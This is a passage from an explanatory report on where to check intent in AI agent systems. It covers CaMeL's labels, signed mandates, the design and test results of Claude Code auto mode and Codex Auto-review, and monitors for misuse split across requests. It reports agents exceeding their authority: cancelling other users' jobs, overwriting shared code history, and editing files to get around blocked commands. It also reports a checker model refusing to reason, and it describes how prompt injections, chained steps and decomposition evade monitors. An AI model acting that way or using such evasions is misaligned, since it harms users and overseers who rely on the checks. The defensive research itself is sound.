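*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines mathematically what labels should guarantee, namely that changes to untrusted data never influence a value marked as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that CaMeL's interpreter doesn't always achieve this. Suppose a plan begins by marking a payment as approved and cancels the approval if the supplier's website shows a warning. If an attacker removes the warning, the cancelling step never runs, and the approval can keep its trusted label even though the attacker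 influenced it. Multi-CaMeL uses an extended version of the same interpreter and has the same weakness.

### What a signature does not prove

All these designs start from the user's request, so they need a reliable record of it. The user can sign that record cryptographically. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses signed "mandates" to record what the user asked for. An orchestrator can still reword its instructions to a subagent, but it can't alter the signed record without invalidating the signature. A payment service can then compare the purchase with the record.

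The benefit depends on what the user signs. If the departing employee had signed the original sentence, the mention of a new employer would have reached the mail tool intact. If the employee had instead signed a summary drafted by the assistant, the signature would have protected only that summary, which would have already left out the new employer.

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed this exact record, but not that the signer was allowed to make the request. Safin and colleagues tested these separately in a chain of agents where each action needed both a signed, single-use token and approval from a separate policy check. They gave the attacker the signing key and then removed one safeguard at a time. The unsafe actions went through with only the token, just as they did with no protection, but none went through with only the policy check.

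That comparison was a single run of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and the policy came from the same labels the researchers used to grade the results. A policy written without those labels also stopped every unsafe action, though only in tests that used the tokens as well. Signatures are still useful against attackers who don't have the key, because they prevent forgery and can limit an approval to one task.

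A signature also doesn't show the signer's purpose. If the departing employee signed the request to send the customer list, the company could later identify who asked for the transfer, but the list would already have been sent.

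## Where to check intent

Grants, labels and signatures don't stop the departing employee, who has all the permissions the request needs. Catching that employee requires judging intent, which can mean checking whether an action matches what the user asked for or whether the user should get it. The first check can catch an orchestrator that emails the whole customer list to someone when the marketing manager asked only how many customers the company has. It doesn't catch the departing employee, because the employee asked for the list and got it.

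### What a check can see from each place

A check on the original request receives the user's own words, including the phrase about a new employer, and takes only one call per request. But it runs before the agent has opened any page or file, so it can't detect a planted instruction or a fake login page. In many OS-Blind tasks, the danger appeared only on the screen.

A check at the hand-off can compare the orchestrator's instruction with the original request, provided it has access to both. It could detect that a list of novels has led to a question about a film, or that nobody asked the assistant to send a file. Very small subtasks give it little to assess, which fits the finding that GPT-5 refused more often when it had to write larger subtasks.

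A subagent that receives the original request along with the rewritten one can compare the two itself. It also has the page or file it is working on, which no earlier check had. However, its job is to finish its own part, so it may treat the rest of the original request as background.

A check just before an action uses the final values, such as the table, file or address, and no model can reword them afterwards. In a long task, it may have to run hundreds of times. It can still miss harm that comes from a combination of actions, especially if it doesn't receive the earlier ones.

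A check run when a subagent reports back can cover everything the subagent did. It can't undo actions such as sending an email, but it can warn the orchestrator not to rely on a hijacked subagent's report. A monitor that keeps a record of each user's requests can also connect pieces of a task that a wrongdoer spread over several conversations.

| Place | What the check sees | What it misses | Main cost |
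|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | The user's words and stated reasons | Anything the agent finds later | Refusing harmless requests that sound alarming |
| Hand-off | The orchestrator's instruction and, if supplied, the request | What the subagent will read and do | One call per subtask |
| Inside the subagent | The subtask, the original request and the material at hand | The work of other subagents | Longer prompts, and wider exposure of private details and planted text |
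| Before an action | Exact targets and values | Unstated purposes, and harm spread over several actions | A call and a short delay for each action |
| On return | All of the subagent's actions | Any chance to prevent those actions | Extra reading, and useful work lost if the system discards a good result |
| Across requests | Patterns in one user's history | Requests from other accounts or to other companies | Stored histories, and innocent users flagged |

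### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, combines several of these checks. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running most commands or editing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and many stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead.

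Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent freely read and search files, and edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes through version control. The classifier handles actions that could do more damage, including running shell commands, making web requests, calling outside services and creating subagents.

The classifier, which at launch ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. A blocked agent is told why and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do.

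The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job". The agent searches a shared computing cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier should block this, because the user never named that job and it might belong to someone else.

### Why the classifier reads so little

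The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose because an agent working to finish its task can produce persuasive arguments for a bad action, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it earlier.

The classifier's input also leaves out tool results, because they are the main route for planted instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to upload the project's passwords to a website "for validation", and the agent tries to do so. The classifier never receives the file, but it can block the upload simply because the user didn't ask for it.

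When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's prose and the tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the request, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is lost provenance. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), nine models judged recorded actions under a common procedure, with clear rules about whose jobs the agent could cancel. The models approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they couldn't read tool results, and 4% when they could. The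 job's owner often appeared only in the result of an earlier search.

None of those tool results contained text meant to mislead the checker, so the experiment shows the benefit of reading tool results but not the danger. One compromise is to give the classifier selected facts without the surrounding text. Auto mode now does this in some cases. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, it gives the classifier the current state of the project's files.

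OpenAI chose differently for Codex, its programming agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent typically receives the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results. It can also look things up without changing anything. But it reviews only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mostly because they cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex works.

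*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's workload with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The reviewer examined 720 of them and refused seven. In synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks from three categories. OpenAI and Anthropic used different test sets, so we can't use these figures to tell which design is better.

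### Checks when work goes out and comes back

A subagent in Claude Code has its own classifier, which reads the user messages in the subagent's conversation. The task the orchestrator assigns is one of those messages, so even a task it invented would look fully authorised.

For this reason, Anthropic also runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates. At that point, the classifier still has the real user's messages, so it can identify the delegation as the agent's own choice and block the subagent from starting.

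*Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, reports a test in which researchers told Claude Code to make particular tool calls and recorded auto mode's verdicts. Auto mode blocked some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message. This isn't necessarily a fault, since auto mode is supposed to respect what users ask for. But it suggests that a subagent's classifier might accept an orchestrator's instruction just as readily.

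The check at delegation can't cover what the subagent reads later. A web page might hijack the subagent partway through the task, so the classifier reviews all of the subagent's actions before the results go back to the delegating agent. If the classifier finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results.

A warning preserves any useful work, but the orchestrator still has to act on it. In the TrustFork tests, orchestrators often went along with a risky subagent even after another subagent had contradicted it. They might be more likely to act on a warning from a classifier, but Anthropic's figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how well either hand-off check works.

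### What the first figures showed

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick decision only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

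Reasoning corrects most of the classifier's false alarms, but it also reverses some correct ones. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It represents about nine of the 52 actions in the sample, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated a user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

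### The case for making it the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August most new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode. Its main evidence was a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

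The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage. Still, real users approve 97% of permission requests, so the habit of approving them is not confined to the study. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The study is weaker evidence about judging intent, because the commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user had asked for. Anthropic's rejection rates are more relevant to where a person should check. Users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections must concern quality rather than safety, but people seem to look harder at a whole plan than at one step.

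Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Two outside organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

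Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This mostly reflects how well the models themselves resist these attacks, since on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what a reviewer can add. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review.

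In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that any version could stop a malicious software package that presents its attack as a normal step in running the tests.

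A later attack partly supports that doubt. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes how the researcher Rehberger got auto mode to allow a series of individually reasonable steps that ended in running unwanted code. One variant worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. These samples are tiny, but they show that the commissioned test didn't cover every attack.

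### What independent tests found

In an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests that left the limits of the task unclear, for jobs like deleting old files or restarting a service. Of the actions that exceeded the intended limits, 81.0% went ahead. Edits to project files, which skip the classifier, made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file directly.

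Even among the actions it examined, the classifier allowed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. The 17% from Anthropic's test doesn't contradict this, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests. But people do give vague instructions, and those are the ones that most need a check on intent.

Yang and colleagues explain most of the misses. In November 2026, they ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and through Qwen Code. The agents proposed 143 forbidden actions. For 132 of them, the broken rule appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result. For instance, one user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit.

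The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and had each product judge the same actions again:

| Product | Forbidden actions allowed, original request | Forbidden actions allowed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

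Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, although the improvement for permitted actions in Codex could be due to chance. More powerful checkers didn't have the same effect. When Claude Opus 5.5 was the checker for Claude Code, it refused to answer whenever the system asked it to reason. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so it allowed only one of 24 forbidden actions instead of ten. In another test, the number of permitted actions it blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

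Clear limits did not remove every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer gave 30 forbidden actions a low score for authorisation and a medium score for risk, and allowed 16 of them. The reason in most of its explanations was that the damage would be small or reversible. A reviewer can therefore correctly rate an action as unauthorised and still approve it.

The agents also benefited from clear limits. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. But the limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would forget some. A company could supply some of the missing limits through standing rules or the attenuated grants described earlier, and an agent could ask when the limits are unclear. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often it would have to interrupt the user.

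### Keeping a record across requests

Checking a single session can't help when a wrongdoer spreads a task over many conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters made ordinary requests to a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions.

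Brown and colleagues built a set of difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that well-protected models refuse, then had a weaker model split them into harmless-looking parts. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on the separate parts. Training on examples of such attacks raised the AUC to 0.76.

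Brown and colleagues' monitor judges users instead of single prompts. It keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's history, however old they are, and has a language model read them together. If it kept only the latest requests, an attacker could push out the revealing ones by asking harmless questions. AUC rose from 0.71 for separate prompts to 0.86 for users with Llama-3-70B as the reader, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained classifier.

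These users were simulated and had histories of 10 to 400 requests. The harmless users also asked split-up questions from a test of hazardous knowledge, which probably made them harder to tell apart from attackers than most real users would be. Even so, padding a history with enough harmless questions caused many more false alarms.

When wrongdoers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged users are innocent. Suppose one user in 10,000 is splitting up a harmful task. A monitor that caught every such user and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag about 100 innocent people for each guilty one. A flag could reasonably prompt a closer look, but blocking everyone flagged would be hard to justify.

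The monitor also depends on linking requests from the same person. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can switch between accounts, a situation DecompBench simulates. They argue that opening accounts takes effort and money, that stronger identity checks would increase both, and that frequent switching may look suspicious.

An attack that uses several providers is harder to counter. In Brown and colleagues' set-up, the attacker splits the task and assembles the answers with a model on their own computer, so the provider of the stronger model never sees either step. Dividing the questions between two companies would also leave each with a shorter and less suspicious history. The companies could compare records, but they would have to share information about their users, nearly all of whom are innocent.

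An employer has an easier problem, because its staff log in under their own names. A monitor on the customer database could flag an employee who looks up hundreds of customers one at a time, which checking each lookup separately would not catch. It would still miss someone who copies the customer list in a single export and has never done anything unusual before.

### Passing the original request to the subagent

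If a subagent lacks context, the obvious remedy is to send it the original request. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu et al., 2026) describes a system that does this for some kinds of work. Its orchestrator creates each subagent with an instruction, selected context, a set of tools and a model. For research questions and command-line tasks, but not for software repair, the subagent's prompt also contains the user's original question, marked "for reference".

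On 50 research questions, the system answered 96% correctly when the orchestrator selected the context for its subagents. It scored 86% with no added context and 84% with the orchestrator's entire context, so more text was not always better. The experiment changed only the context, and the original question has a separate place in the prompt, so the results probably don't show what the original question contributes.

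Including the original request can improve accuracy, as in Bu and colleagues' chains of models, and safety, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the user's own instruction in the OS-Blind tests. Neither result shows how a subagent would behave when its subtask conflicts with the original request.

Sending the original request to every subagent can expose private information. If an employee asks the assistant to move next week's meetings because of a hospital appointment, a calendar subagent needs the dates but not the reason. If that subagent belongs to another company, the employer also loses control of that information.

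The original request can also contain planted instructions, like the pasted article whose last line asked the assistant to forward private mail. An orchestrator that asked only for a summary would omit that line, but attaching the original request passes it to the mail subagent, which has the tools to obey it. Labeling the attachment as quoted text with no authority would help, but models don't always follow labels.

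It is safer to give the original request to a checker than to the subagent that does the work. Auto mode does something similar at delegation, when its classifier still has the user's messages. A checker that can only allow or refuse cannot forward mail. It can still make a bad decision if the user's message includes a pasted claim of approval, so pasted text needs its own label in the checker's input too.

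### Whether text can reveal intent

One objection to all of these checks is that nobody can reliably read intent from text. A careful wrongdoer can choose words that suggest a good reason, or split the task as the attacker in DecompBench did. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that strategically hides its aims could also submit a harmless-looking request to Auto-review.

The reply is that a check can compare an action with a request without knowing anyone's private motives. If a user asks to cancel their own job and the agent tries to cancel a colleague's, the request and the job record show the mismatch. Yang and colleagues' results support this reply, since the same checkers made far fewer mistakes once the request stated its limits.

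But this comparison shows only whether the action matches the request. It protects a user from an agent that misunderstands, goes too far or obeys a stranger, but it can't protect the company from the departing employee, because the action matches what the employee requested. Only a rule about which requests to refuse can do that, and the rule has to work even when the employee gives no reason or a false one.

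Anthropic has added such rules to auto mode. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even when the user asks. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A company could treat its customer list the same way, with an exception for the firm that prints its catalogue.
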